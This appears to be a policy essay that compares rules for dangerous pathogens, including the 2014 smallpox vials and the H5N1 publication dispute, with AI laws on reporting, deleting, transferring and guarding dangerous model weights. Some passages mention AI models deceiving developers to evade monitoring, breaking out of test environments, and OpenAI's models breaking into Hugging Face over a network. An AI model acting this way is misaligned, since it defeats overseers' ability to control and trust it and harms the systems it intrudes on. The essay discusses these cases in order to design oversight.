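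California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include injury or death caused by tampering with or stealing a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

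An unexpectedly high score on a hacking test fits none of these descriptions, but it might reach the state through another SB 53 requirement. The largest developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. A summary could include the fact that a model had crossed a threshold even if nothing had gone wrong, but the state might not receive it for months.

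New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California allows. As in California, an incident triggers the reporting requirement, and crossing a capability threshold does not by itself count as an incident.

### One unexpected result under each rule

Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will stay below the company's threshold for cyberattack. Partway through training, on day 0, the model scores above it on a test. Nobody outside the company has used the model, the weights are secure and nobody has been harmed. The company is large enough for all of these laws to apply and has signed the Code of Practice. It notified the Commission before training, when it planned to exceed 10^25 operations. The first row of the table shows a hypothetical version of the select agent rule written for AI models.

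| Rule | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent rule, adapted to AI | Secure the model; report immediately if cyberattack is a named ability | Keep the model secure | Deadline for the written form and for disposal | No further report |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | No new notice | No new notice | No new notice | No new notice |
| EU Code of Practice | Assess the risk; no report yet | No report yet | No report yet | No report until around release |
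| California's SB 53 | No incident report | No incident report | No incident report | No incident report; the result may appear in a later summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | No incident report | No incident report | No incident report | No incident report |

Under the AI laws, the developer would not have to tell any of these governments about the result in the first fifteen days. But if it had not yet notified the Commission and learned on day 0 that its model would meet the condition for systemic risk, its notice would be due by day 14. If the model had deceived the developer's staff to escape monitoring during ordinary use, and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, California's deadline would fall on day 15.

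The adapted select agent rule gets information to the government much faster, but it suits a model in training less well than a stored pathogen. A frozen culture changes little in a week, while a model that is still being trained may change enough that the form is out of date by the day it is due. A report on such a model would therefore need to identify the exact version tested and describe the developer's plans for further training.

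### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

A duty that starts when someone finds a danger gives them a reason not to look for it. The select agent rules are open to this objection because the identification rule does not require anyone to test a specimen. CDC notes in the 2024 proposal that it "does not direct the testing provided by these laboratories".

Hospitals also test because doctors need to know what is making their patients ill. A positive result places a fairly small burden on the laboratory, which has to make a call, complete a form and give up an organism it probably didn't want to keep. An AI developer has a much stronger incentive to avoid finding that its model is dangerous. It has spent heavily on the model and wants to use or sell it, and such a finding may delay the release or require costly monitoring.

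The debate over *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that cause a treatable fever in people, suggests that regulation can also encourage testing. When CDC considered taking three species off the select agent list, one commenter worried that state laboratories might stop accepting samples for confirmation. Another expected hospitals to stop reporting staff exposures, although clinical laboratories reported their staff catching *Brucella* at work more often than any other infection. CDC replied that state laboratories could still offer the tests, and it removed the three species in January 2025. The commenters plainly thought that the listing supported testing and reporting, though their predictions are not evidence of what laboratories did afterwards.

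For AI, the usual reply to the objection is that the law can make testing compulsory. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. California requires its largest developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess dangerous capabilities. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

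Compulsory testing deals with developers that would otherwise run no tests, which is probably a less common problem than weak testing. The leading companies already test their models, and they need many of the results for their own purposes, but they largely control how thorough the tests are. A team that gives a model few attempts, poor tools or little expert help may miss an ability that a determined attacker could bring out. A regulator cannot detect this from the score alone, so it would have to set standards for the test, repeat some of the work or send in outside testers.

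Another solution is to count the deadline from an event that the developer cannot avoid. The 90-day rule for proficiency tests counts from the arrival of the sample, and the EU's presumption similarly relies on the amount of computing power used. A law could give a developer a fixed number of days after a stated point in training to show that its model is below a threshold. A developer that failed to do so would have to report the model and protect it as if it were above the threshold. The monkeypox exclusion likewise places the burden of proof on whoever holds the virus.

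Such a rule would give the developer every reason to test, since ignorance would no longer help. But a low score would help, so the developer would also have some reason to test badly, and outside checks would matter even more. The rule would also catch some harmless models whose developers could not prove them harmless in time. That drawback seems easier to justify if the rule requires only a report than if it bans release.

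Lawmakers could also make honest reporting more attractive. The hospital's report exempts it from a demanding licence, but none of these AI laws offers a comparable reward, because none requires a licence to possess a dangerous model. Lawmakers could instead reduce the penalty for an earlier breach if the developer reported promptly. The same approach might help with forgotten vials, since a laboratory that fears punishment for an old mistake can easily destroy the vial and say nothing.

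## Transferring or destroying what was found

A diagnostic laboratory that identifies a dangerous agent must report it and also transfer or destroy it, normally within the same seven days. Until then, the laboratory must secure the agent against theft, loss or release.

### How the disposal duty works

The seven-day limit has exceptions. The health department's rules in eCFR allow 30 days for botulinum toxin and for a group of toxins made by staphylococcus bacteria. For samples taken from an infected patient, the seven days start when the patient's care ends, so doctors can keep material they are still using. The government can also direct a laboratory to do something else with the agent.

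Destruction is the simpler choice. The laboratory must use "a recognized sterilization or inactivation process" and record the date and method on Form 4.

A transfer involves more people. eCFR's *Transfers*, the Agriculture Department's version of the procedure, requires the recipient to hold a registration that covers the agent. CDC or APHIS must approve the shipment beforehand, and the approval expires after 30 days, or immediately if any of the facts it was based on change. The recipient must confirm arrival within two business days. If the package is 48 hours late, or so damaged that the agent may have escaped, the recipient must tell the government immediately.

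An unregistered laboratory may not keep the agent for any purpose. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of Identification of Select Agent or Toxin* warns that keeping a sample even as a positive control, a known specimen used to check that a test works, would break federal law. A laboratory registered for that agent can tick "retained" on the form and name the scientist who has taken responsibility for it.

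These rules are a small burden on a hospital, because it keeps the diagnosis after destroying the sample. Sterilising a culture is cheap and easy to document. If the hospital would rather transfer it, registered laboratories are equipped to receive it. An AI developer is in a much harder position because the dangerous object is the product it set out to make.

### The smallpox vials of 2014

On 1 July 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing out a cold room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland before his laboratory moved. He found 12 cardboard boxes that were not his. They held 327 sealed glass vials, and one label read "Variola", the name of the smallpox virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories were supposed to hold the virus, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one in Russia.

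According to FDA (2016), the scientist read the label at about 12:30 p.m., but nobody told NIH's Responsible Official until about 5:30. An FDA manager then put the boxes into a larger cardboard box, taped it shut and carried it by hand to another building, where the official locked it in a registered high-containment laboratory. The FBI and CDC knew about the discovery by 6:35. Access logs show that nobody entered the laboratory again until 7 July, when CDC and FBI staff began an inventory.

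CDC took 16 vials away that day. Six were labelled as smallpox, one as another virus, and nine had labels that did not positively identify their contents. CIDRAP's *Decades-old smallpox samples turn up in federal lab*, a news report from that month, says CDC expected its tests for live virus to take about two weeks and planned to destroy the samples afterwards. In October, CDC staff told WHO's advisory committee on smallpox research that the vials had contained viable virus and that CDC had sequenced its full genome. CDC destroyed all 16 vials on 24 February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

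Of the other 311 vials, government laboratories destroyed 195 and kept 116 for research.

The seven-day exemption does not cover forgotten vials. The smallpox vials still reached CDC within a week, but destroying them took almost eight months. The wait probably added little danger, since the vials were in one of the two laboratories meant to hold the virus, and it gave CDC time to find out what they contained. The riskiest period was the first afternoon, when the boxes sat in an ordinary cold room and were then carried across the campus, sealed with packing tape. FDA's review criticised the packaging and the delay in telling the right officials. A rule for AI models might require a model to be secured within hours but allow much longer to decide what to do with it.

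### Handing a model to somebody else

A transfer improves safety only if the recipient can guard the pathogen or model better than the sender can. That is usually true when a hospital sends a culture to a registered laboratory. A company that has just trained one of the world's most capable models may have no such recipient, because few rivals are likely to have much stronger security. Sending the model to one would also mean giving a competitor the company's main asset.

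A government body is a more plausible recipient, particularly one with classified computer networks. To do more than store the model, it would need secure computers large enough to run it and staff who knew how to use it. It would also acquire the model's abilities, so a state that took custody of a model good at cyberattacks would gain a weapon, and other countries might not believe it was holding the model only for safekeeping. The select agent rules offer a small precedent for limiting what a recipient may do. Anyone transferring a listed toxin must document that the recipient has a legitimate need for it, such as protective research. A custody law for AI could similarly restrict the recipient to storage, testing or defensive work.

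Moving weights also differs from moving a vial because sending a file leaves the original in place, so the transfer reduces the danger only if the sender then deletes that original. The biological procedure depends partly on somebody noticing that a package is late or damaged, but an intruder can copy a file in transit without delaying or damaging it. Encryption can make an intercepted copy useless, so the larger risk is probably at the receiving site, which has its own administrators, software and weaknesses.

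Transfer makes more sense for people who hold a dangerous model but cannot protect it, such as a university group whose model proves far more capable than expected, or a bankrupt developer whose weights are still on rented servers. Their position is much closer to the hospital's. But the hospital can meet a seven-day deadline because the government has already registered laboratories that can take the agent. An AI regulator would also have to approve recipients in advance.

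### When deleting a model would remove the danger

The argument for deletion starts from the fact that nobody can steal or misuse a model that no longer exists. If a model is dangerous enough, the developer should therefore delete it. But deletion removes the danger only if three other things are true:

1. No usable copy survives.
2. Nobody can easily make the model again.
3. Nobody else has a model with the same ability, or will have one soon.

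**Surviving copies.** Developers save checkpoints during training and keep backups. Once a model is in use, its weights may sit on many servers, some in another company's data centre. A developer could tell a regulator what it destroyed, when and how, as a laboratory does on Form 4. That record would show that certain files were gone but could not rule out other copies.

The smallpox case left the same doubt. According to WHO's committee, the United States searched its government laboratories after the discovery and found no more of the virus. The virologist Peter Jahrling had warned that such a search might fail because disorganised scientists could have put samples in unexpected places decades earlier. "You could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it," he said in *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* (Reardon, 2014). FDA had not made a complete inventory when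 smallpox was eradicated or when the select agent programme took its present form in 2003. After the discovery, it inventoried all its storage areas and required one named person to be responsible for each unit holding hazardous agents.

A developer that had kept a similar inventory since the start of training could claim much more credibly to have deleted every copy. An outside auditor could compare the deletion record with the inventory and with server logs, though the comparison would not reveal a copy that somebody had already stolen. Once a model's weights have leaked, as LLaMA's did in 2023, deleting the original does not remove the copies other people hold.

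The select agent list covers some of the material from which a laboratory could rebuild an agent, including genetic material that can produce infectious forms of a listed virus. A laboratory therefore can't avoid the rules by keeping that material instead of the virus. A deletion rule would likewise need to cover recent checkpoints, because a developer that erased the finished model but kept a copy from a week earlier could repeat the last week of training.

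A rule that covers checkpoints would still leave out the training data, the code and what the staff have learned. The select agent list has a similar limit, since it regulates physical genetic material but not a written genome, and CDC had sequenced the smallpox virus before destroying the vials. A developer with enough computing power could retrain the model, probably for less money because it would already know which experiments had failed. It could also recreate the danger unintentionally. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements, the next model trained with them would probably have that ability too, so deletion would achieve little unless the company also stopped training similar models.

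Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If the trend continued, deleting the model would have delayed the arrival of its abilities by about that long at most, and by less if another developer was also ahead of the trend. The delay could be valuable if software companies used it to fix flaws, but deletion would also have deprived the companies in Anthropic's partner programme of a tool for fixing them.

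Deleting a dangerous model can be worthwhile even when someone else has an equally capable one. CDC destroyed the NIH smallpox vials even though two official stocks remained, which helped confine the virus to the places meant to guard it. A poorly protected copy of a model likewise adds to the risk even if a well-protected company has an equivalent model, because a thief can steal the easier target. This favours deleting spare and poorly guarded copies first, and greatly weakens the case for deleting a developer's best-guarded copy.

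### The cost of deletion

A developer that deletes a leading model loses the computing time it used for training and the income it expected to earn. If that loss were large enough, developers would have more reason to test badly.

Supporters of deletion could reply that the developer could keep its data and code and train the model again once its safeguards were ready. This would reduce the developer's loss, but it would reduce the benefit of deletion about as much, because deletion would gain only the time it takes to retrain. Destroying the data and code as well would gain more time, but few developers would accept that without a legal order.

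Another objection to prompt deletion is that researchers and investigators may need the model. If a model breaks out of a test environment, they will want to run it again under controlled conditions to learn why, and to check whether other models trained the same way have the same fault. Deleting it promptly would destroy the best evidence. CDC had a similar reason to test the smallpox vials before destroying them. The words "unless directed otherwise" in the select agent rules let the government tell a laboratory to keep an agent past the deadline in such cases. An AI law with a deletion deadline would need a similar clause, and the government would probably use it often.

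A developer might also propose removing the dangerous ability and keeping the rest of the model. Laboratories do something like this when they kill an agent but preserve the features they want to study. The killed agent falls outside the regulations if the laboratory uses a validated procedure and then tests the material to confirm that nothing viable remains. If a procedure fails, a registered laboratory's Responsible Official must investigate why.

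Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not meet this standard, because the model would still have the ability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, notes that people can probably bypass or remove such safeguards easily with further training. A developer that claimed to have removed the ability would have to pass an equivalent of the laboratory's viability test. Skilled testers could try to restore the ability through further training, with as much money and time as a realistic attacker would have. If they failed, the regulator would have some evidence that the model was safer, though an attacker with a better method might still succeed.

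### Who could order a transfer or deletion

Anthropic's 2025 policy included a promise to delete a model's weights if the company could not protect them. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it would first use temporary measures that gave equal protection, such as storing the weights on an isolated network built only for that purpose. If no such measure could keep the weights secure enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights", though it expected to need this step rarely. A dangerous ability alone was no reason to delete a model. Anthropic would also not train a comparable or more capable model until its security was good enough, which partly addressed the problem that a deleted model can be made again. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026, and since the policy was voluntary, no regulator could have enforced the promise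 directly.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose reporting duties but no duty to transfer or delete the model. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act goes somewhat further. It allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, but the provider can do all of this and still keep the weights.

American regulators have required companies to delete models because the companies had misused data to build them, rather than because the models were dangerous. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built with its users' photos. The aim was to stop the company benefiting from that misuse, so a forgotten backup would have mattered less than a backup of a model that could help someone build a weapon.

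In an earlier memo, LawAI, a legal research institute, reviewed existing federal powers that could help the government track and license frontier models. It rated the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising and the Federal Select Agent Program among the less promising, and concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation. At the time, a 2023 executive order required companies to tell the Commerce Department who possessed the weights of certain powerful models and how those weights were protected. Such a record would have helped check a transfer or deletion, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

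Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, studied the constitutional limits on American laws that would require approval to train or release a model. They argue that the First Amendment's free speech protection probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They draw on a 1990s dispute over encryption software, in which an appeals court treated instructions meant only for a machine differently from code that people read. They stress that the case is not a binding precedent and that the law remains unsettled. If they are right, a government could order a developer to erase its weights more easily than it could stop researchers from publishing how to make them, even though a capable developer could replace the erased weights.

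Mark and Scher also advise legislators to define what right a developer has to develop a model and when that right begins, so that it is clear what procedure the government must follow before interfering with it. They are discussing approval, but the issue would be sharper for deletion because the developer has already paid for the model and owns it. The developer would probably also claim compensation, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A deletion law would therefore need an appeals procedure, and a seven-day deadline would leave little time for an appeal.

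### Keeping the model under guard

A laboratory that often handles select agents can register and keep them, but it must then meet much stricter security requirements. It must write a security plan based on the risks at its site, separate the agents from public areas and run a drill at least once a year. It must also check its whole stock of the affected agents when it moves a collection, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss.

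Security requirements are stricter for more dangerous agents. For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory needs at least three physical barriers, and security staff or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm unless the barriers can delay an intruder until they arrive. For smallpox, the rules add a fourth barrier and security guards, and require a Top Secret clearance for anyone who works with the virus unescorted.

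An AI regulator could adopt this graded structure. The select agent rules' definition of access would be particularly useful, since it covers anyone able to gain possession of an agent, even if they never touch it. For AI, this would include every engineer and system administrator who could copy the weights. A developer that counted them would learn how many people it was trusting, and might find that many of them don't need that access.

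The ASL-3 security that Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not an employee who already had access to the systems that process the weights, or a state programme that singled out the company. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends stronger security for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Such models would probably need security close to level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. That level is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

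A model can still do harm after its weights are locked up if the developer keeps running it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face by acting over a network, and better protection against theft would not have stopped them. The select agent rules partly address this risk, because a registration covers specific activities as well as specific agents, and the laboratory needs approval before changing either. A developer's registration could permit storage and isolated testing but not everyday use by staff, and the regulator could widen it as the safeguards improved. This would preserve the model for research and avoid most of the waste of deleting it, although the developer would still lose income while it waited.

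Registration also gives the government a way to force disposal later. If it suspends or revokes a laboratory's registration, the laboratory must immediately stop all use of the agent, secure it, and follow the health department's instructions for disposing of it. An AI regulator with the same power could let a developer keep a dangerous model as long as its security passed inspection, and order a transfer or deletion if the security failed. The regulator would have to decide quickly after a failed inspection, because somebody might already have copied the weights.

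## The H5N1 studies and the attempt to withhold their results

In the bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012, governments had little trouble securing the new viruses, which were already in high-containment laboratories. The experts the WHO consulted saw no purpose in destroying them. The United States tried instead to keep the details of two scientific papers out of print, and gave up after four months. An AI developer that wants to warn people about a dangerous ability without spreading it faces a similar problem.

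### What the two groups were looking for

The H5N1 virus seldom infects people, but it often kills those it does infect. By February 2013 the WHO had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry. Nobody knew whether H5N1 could ever spread easily from person to person, and the answer affected how much governments should spend preparing for it.

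The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, paid several researchers to look for genetic changes that would let the virus spread in this way. Two groups, working independently and using different methods, produced viruses that passed through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Scientists often use ferrets as stand-ins for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

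*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes Fouchier on his motives. Until a few years earlier, respected virologists had believed that H5N1 could never spread through the air between mammals. Fouchier was not convinced, so he decided "to make a virus that is transmissible". He compared the work to research on predicting earthquakes and tsunamis.

Fouchier announced his result in September 2011 at a flu conference in Malta. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid", its outcome "very bad news", and the virus probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. Doherty and Thomas (2012), in *Dangerous for ferrets*, remember the experiment as the talk of the meeting. They learned of Kawaoka's similar findings only later.

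Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, an American journal, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*, a British one. Each paper was due to appear outside the country where the group had done the experiments, which limited what any single government could do about publication.

### The advice to publish without the details

The manuscripts reached the White House's national security staff, who took their concerns to the health department. The department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, recalls that its members spent hundreds of hours on the two papers, all in private.

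On 20 December 2011 NIH announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also wanted the authors to say more about the benefits of the work and the safety measures they had taken. The vote was unanimous, as it had been in 2005, when the board favoured publishing in full a paper on re-creating the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

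Board members explained their recommendation, which they called unprecedented in the life sciences, in a January 2012 article that the National Academies reprinted. They feared that the full papers would help a person, organisation or government make a similar virus, and they judged that this harm outweighed the benefit of publication. They still thought the bare result was worth announcing, because countries could then prepare for such a virus to arise in nature.

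The second part of the plan received less attention at the time. The US government promised to set up a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as scientists who monitor flu viruses. Redaction made sense only if this worked, because otherwise it would keep the details from the health officials in affected countries who could use them most.

### The researchers' moratorium

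Fouchier and Kawaoka at first accepted the board's advice. On 20 January 2012 they and 39 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in some of their work. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the pause covered experiments that could make highly pathogenic H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and any work on the viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and the CDC said they would observe the pause too.

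The researchers had a practical reason to pause their work voluntarily. In an interview reported in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, Fouchier acknowledged that they were worried about governments stepping in to stop the research. Volunteering let them keep control over what the pause covered and when it would end. The pause came after both viruses had been created and both papers finished, so it could prevent further experiments but had no effect on the results in dispute.

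The 60-day pause lasted a year. In February the WHO's experts advised the researchers to continue it until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for this work. Canada decided that viruses of this kind needed BSL-4, the highest level of containment, while the Dutch government's advisers were satisfied with an enhanced version of BSL-3. That October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) described these reviews and argued for resuming the research in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*.

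Forty scientists declared the moratorium over in January 2013. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* reports that they said its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. Work would restart only where a government had set clear rules. That still excluded the United States, which funded more flu research than any other country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. The American government imposed a funding pause in 2014.

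### The WHO meeting and the objections to redaction

Twenty-two people met at the WHO in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security.

The group then tried to work out how the promised channel for the details would operate. Somebody would have to set the criteria for access, judge each request and send the information securely to laboratories worldwide, and the recipients would have to keep it confidential. The group could not see how to arrange this quickly under national and international law, and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers.

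They also doubted that redaction would conceal much, because the methods were already widely used and a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out the missing details. This partly conflicts with the complaint that redaction would deprive health laboratories of vital information, since scientists at some of those laboratories could work out the details too. But a laboratory that screens samples from poultry markets needs a list of changes to look for, and it may have neither the staff nor the permission to rediscover them by experiment.

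The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO members had adopted in 2011, complicated the attempt to withhold the results. Under the Framework, countries share flu samples and receive a share of the benefits from research on them. The Congressional Research Service points out that a country denied the results of such research might stop sending samples. Withholding the results to prevent misuse of the virus could therefore have left everyone with less warning of a natural pandemic.

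The participants preferred full publication, but only after a review of the safety questions and a plan for explaining the studies to the public. They were hardly neutral about the value of the experiments. Tu, in *Between Publishing and Perishing?*, describes them as prominent virologists and one bioethicist, and the WHO had told them to settle practical questions and leave the broader ones for later. Their finding that nobody had a workable channel is more convincing, because it did not depend on how much they valued the research, and the health department later reached the same conclusion.

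### The board reverses its advice

Fouchier and Kawaoka had presented new data in Geneva, so NIH asked them to revise their papers and called the NSABB back. The board met on 29 and 30 March 2012. It questioned both researchers, saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature and received a classified briefing. It then voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

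The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers did not seem to give anyone the means to do serious harm in the near term, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and airborne. The new field data suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as hoarding information useful to public health and would cooperate less.

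Unlike the majority, the six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as pathogenic as the natural strain it came from. They also thought the paper would soon enable misuse. They doubted its benefits because natural viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones, and because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a transmissible strain before it spread.

Fouchier's account had changed greatly since he described the viruses in Malta. According to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, the revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. The board had first voted on a less complete account of the danger, so its reversal was partly a correction. AI evaluators can face the same problem when later tests fail to confirm an ability that early results suggested, or reveal one that early results missed.

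Some of the dissent was about the process. One of the six complained that NIH, which manages the board, had chosen speakers who favoured publication. NIH replied to the allegation in writing. Ehrlich notes that NIAID's director took part in the debate as a non-voting member, although his institute had paid for the research. Ehrlich later proposed replacing the board with an independent presidential commission that would limit a funding agency's role in discussions of studies it had funded.

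The board remained open to withholding some results. It advised Fouchier to leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne. It also urged the government to develop a secure way of sharing sensitive findings, because it expected more of them "in the very near future".

The health department accepted the new advice on 20 April 2012. According to the National Academies' timeline, *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

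### The Dutch export licence

The American debate over whether to recommend redaction took the Dutch government by surprise. While the debate continued, the Dutch government found that it might have the power to require redaction. An export licence seemed to be the only instrument available, according to slides published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA, 2021).

Dutch export controls applied to knowledge as well as goods. They normally exempted fundamental research, which is not aimed at a commercial product, but the authorities decided the exemption did not cover Fouchier's paper. On 7 March the health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Violators could face six years in prison and a fine of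 about $102,000.

Fouchier regarded this as censorship. In mid-April he said he would send the revised paper to *Science* without a licence, as CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reports. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence before the end of the month.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the export licence requirement. In September 2013 the district court sided with the government, so similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a licence before publication. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), it did so on procedural grounds, because Fouchier had applied for and received a licence and the lower court should therefore never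 have taken up the case.

After the annulment, no appeal court had decided the main legal question of whether a European government may require a licence for a scientific paper of this kind. The Dutch government had no law written for hazardous knowledge, so it used an export law. That law let it threaten a scientist with prison but gave it no way to share the details safely with the people who needed them.

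### Why the attempt to withhold the details failed

The American health department had paid for both studies but had no authority over the journals. An earlier attempt to persuade a journal, on security grounds, not to publish a paper had failed. *Science* and *Nature* held the H5N1 papers back voluntarily, and *Nature* also commissioned its own risk assessment, which favoured full publication. *Nature*'s editors then announced that they would not consider redacting key details of any future paper or limiting access to chosen readers. The editors of *Science* were more sympathetic to restricted access and supported an international system for giving access to readers with a need to know.

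The government's one stronger power was to classify the research. Under NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and classification is the right tool when security requires secrecy. Tu argues that the NSABB stepped outside this policy by inventing an option between publication and classification that lacked both the openness of publication and the legal protections of classification. But classification would have suited the case badly, because one of the laboratories was in Rotterdam and many of the people who needed the details worked for foreign governments and had no American security clearance.

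American export law made the middle course riskier still for universities. Fundamental research is exempt from export controls only if it doesn't have to undergo a security review before publication. If a grant required such a review, the research could lose the exemption, and even explaining it to a foreign colleague inside the United States might require a licence. A university that accepted the review out of caution would have risked penalties for itself and its staff.

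By the time the board met, Fouchier had described his result at a conference, and scientists outside the two laboratories knew some of the methods. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University scientist who wanted to end this kind of research, called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile".

Even a working channel might not have been safe, because it would have given the details to hundreds of scientists in many countries. Tu asks whether it would have stopped Bruce Ivins, the government anthrax researcher whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 letters. Ivins would presumably have qualified for access. Checking for a professional need keeps out strangers but offers little protection against a trusted expert who means harm. The NSABB's majority and minority both still wanted such a system, presumably because the alternatives were to share the details with everyone or with nobody.

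### The arguments over the research itself

Some critics worried more about a laboratory accident than about publication, and they objected to the experiments themselves. Redacting the papers would not have made an accident less likely.

Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh, thought engineering such viruses was too dangerous to continue. According to MDedge, a medical news service, he argued that researchers could learn similar things by studying mutations already occurring in nature. Other critics pointed out that the 1918 pandemic virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected than natural H5N1 does, and that even licensed laboratories have had accidental releases.

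In response to fears of misuse, Fouchier argued that terrorists had much easier options than difficult virology. He said the research was useful because a country that found the dangerous mutations in its poultry could act aggressively to stamp out the outbreak. Kawaoka's group also reported that existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against its virus, a useful finding that made an accident less worrying. But Kawaoka thought it more important to watch for dangerous traits than for particular mutations. If he was right, surveillance depended less on the exact list of mutations, and the case for publishing that list was somewhat weaker than Fouchier suggested.

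Most of the experts agreed that a flu pandemic would come eventually, that research could reduce its harm, and that this research added some risk. They disagreed about how large the benefit and the risk were. The Congressional Research Service observes that no accepted method exists for calculating the probabilities, so careful analysts could reach different answers. In March 2012 the NSABB's 18 voting members were still divided, even though they had classified information and the authors were present.

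### Who was surprised

The two groups behind the H5N1 studies found what they were looking for, although the studies are often treated as research that got out of hand. The groups could not be sure of success, and Doherty and Thomas heard that others had tried and failed. Fouchier's remark about "very bad news" suggests that he was dismayed by what success implied. Still, both he and the institute that funded him knew before he started which property he wanted the virus to have.

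The officials responsible for oversight were much more surprised. NIH did not know that the results raised security concerns until the researchers submitted their papers. Ehrlich thinks NIH should have known, because experiments of this kind fell within categories of concern that the National Research Council had set out in 2004 and the NSABB in 2007. Officials overlooked a foreseeable result, and a government can correct that kind of failure by reviewing proposals and checking on projects while they run.

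Australian mousepox research is a better biological example of an unexpected hazard. In 2001, scientists working on fertility and pest control found that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The finding caused alarm because mousepox is closely related to smallpox. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the American dual-use policy of March 2012 would have caught such a project. The policy covered only listed pathogens, and nothing in a pest control proposal would have pointed to the result.

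An AI model that exceeds its developer's forecast falls between these cases, since the developer wanted a generally more capable model but was not seeking that particular result. The H5N1 case is therefore of limited help in foreseeing such a result or deciding when to stop training. A company that deliberately trains a model to find software flaws for defenders is much closer to Fouchier's position, and an overseer could reasonably ask to review that plan in advance.

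The H5N1 case is a more useful precedent for what happens after a dangerous result exists. Someone then has to decide who may have the information, and whether the discovery was planned matters little to that decision. The WHO's experts would have had the same difficulties if they had tried to share the mousepox details selectively.

### What an AI developer can withhold

Withholding a model's weights is a stronger measure than redacting a flu paper, because it keeps back the working model itself rather than some of the instructions. But the measure depends entirely on security, as the leak of LLaMA in 2023 showed. Even the full flu papers would have been useless without a laboratory, materials and considerable skill, whereas a person who obtains the weights needs only enough computing power to run them. Developers also can't redact weights the way an editor cuts a paragraph, because nobody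 knows how to remove one dangerous ability cleanly and leave everything else intact.

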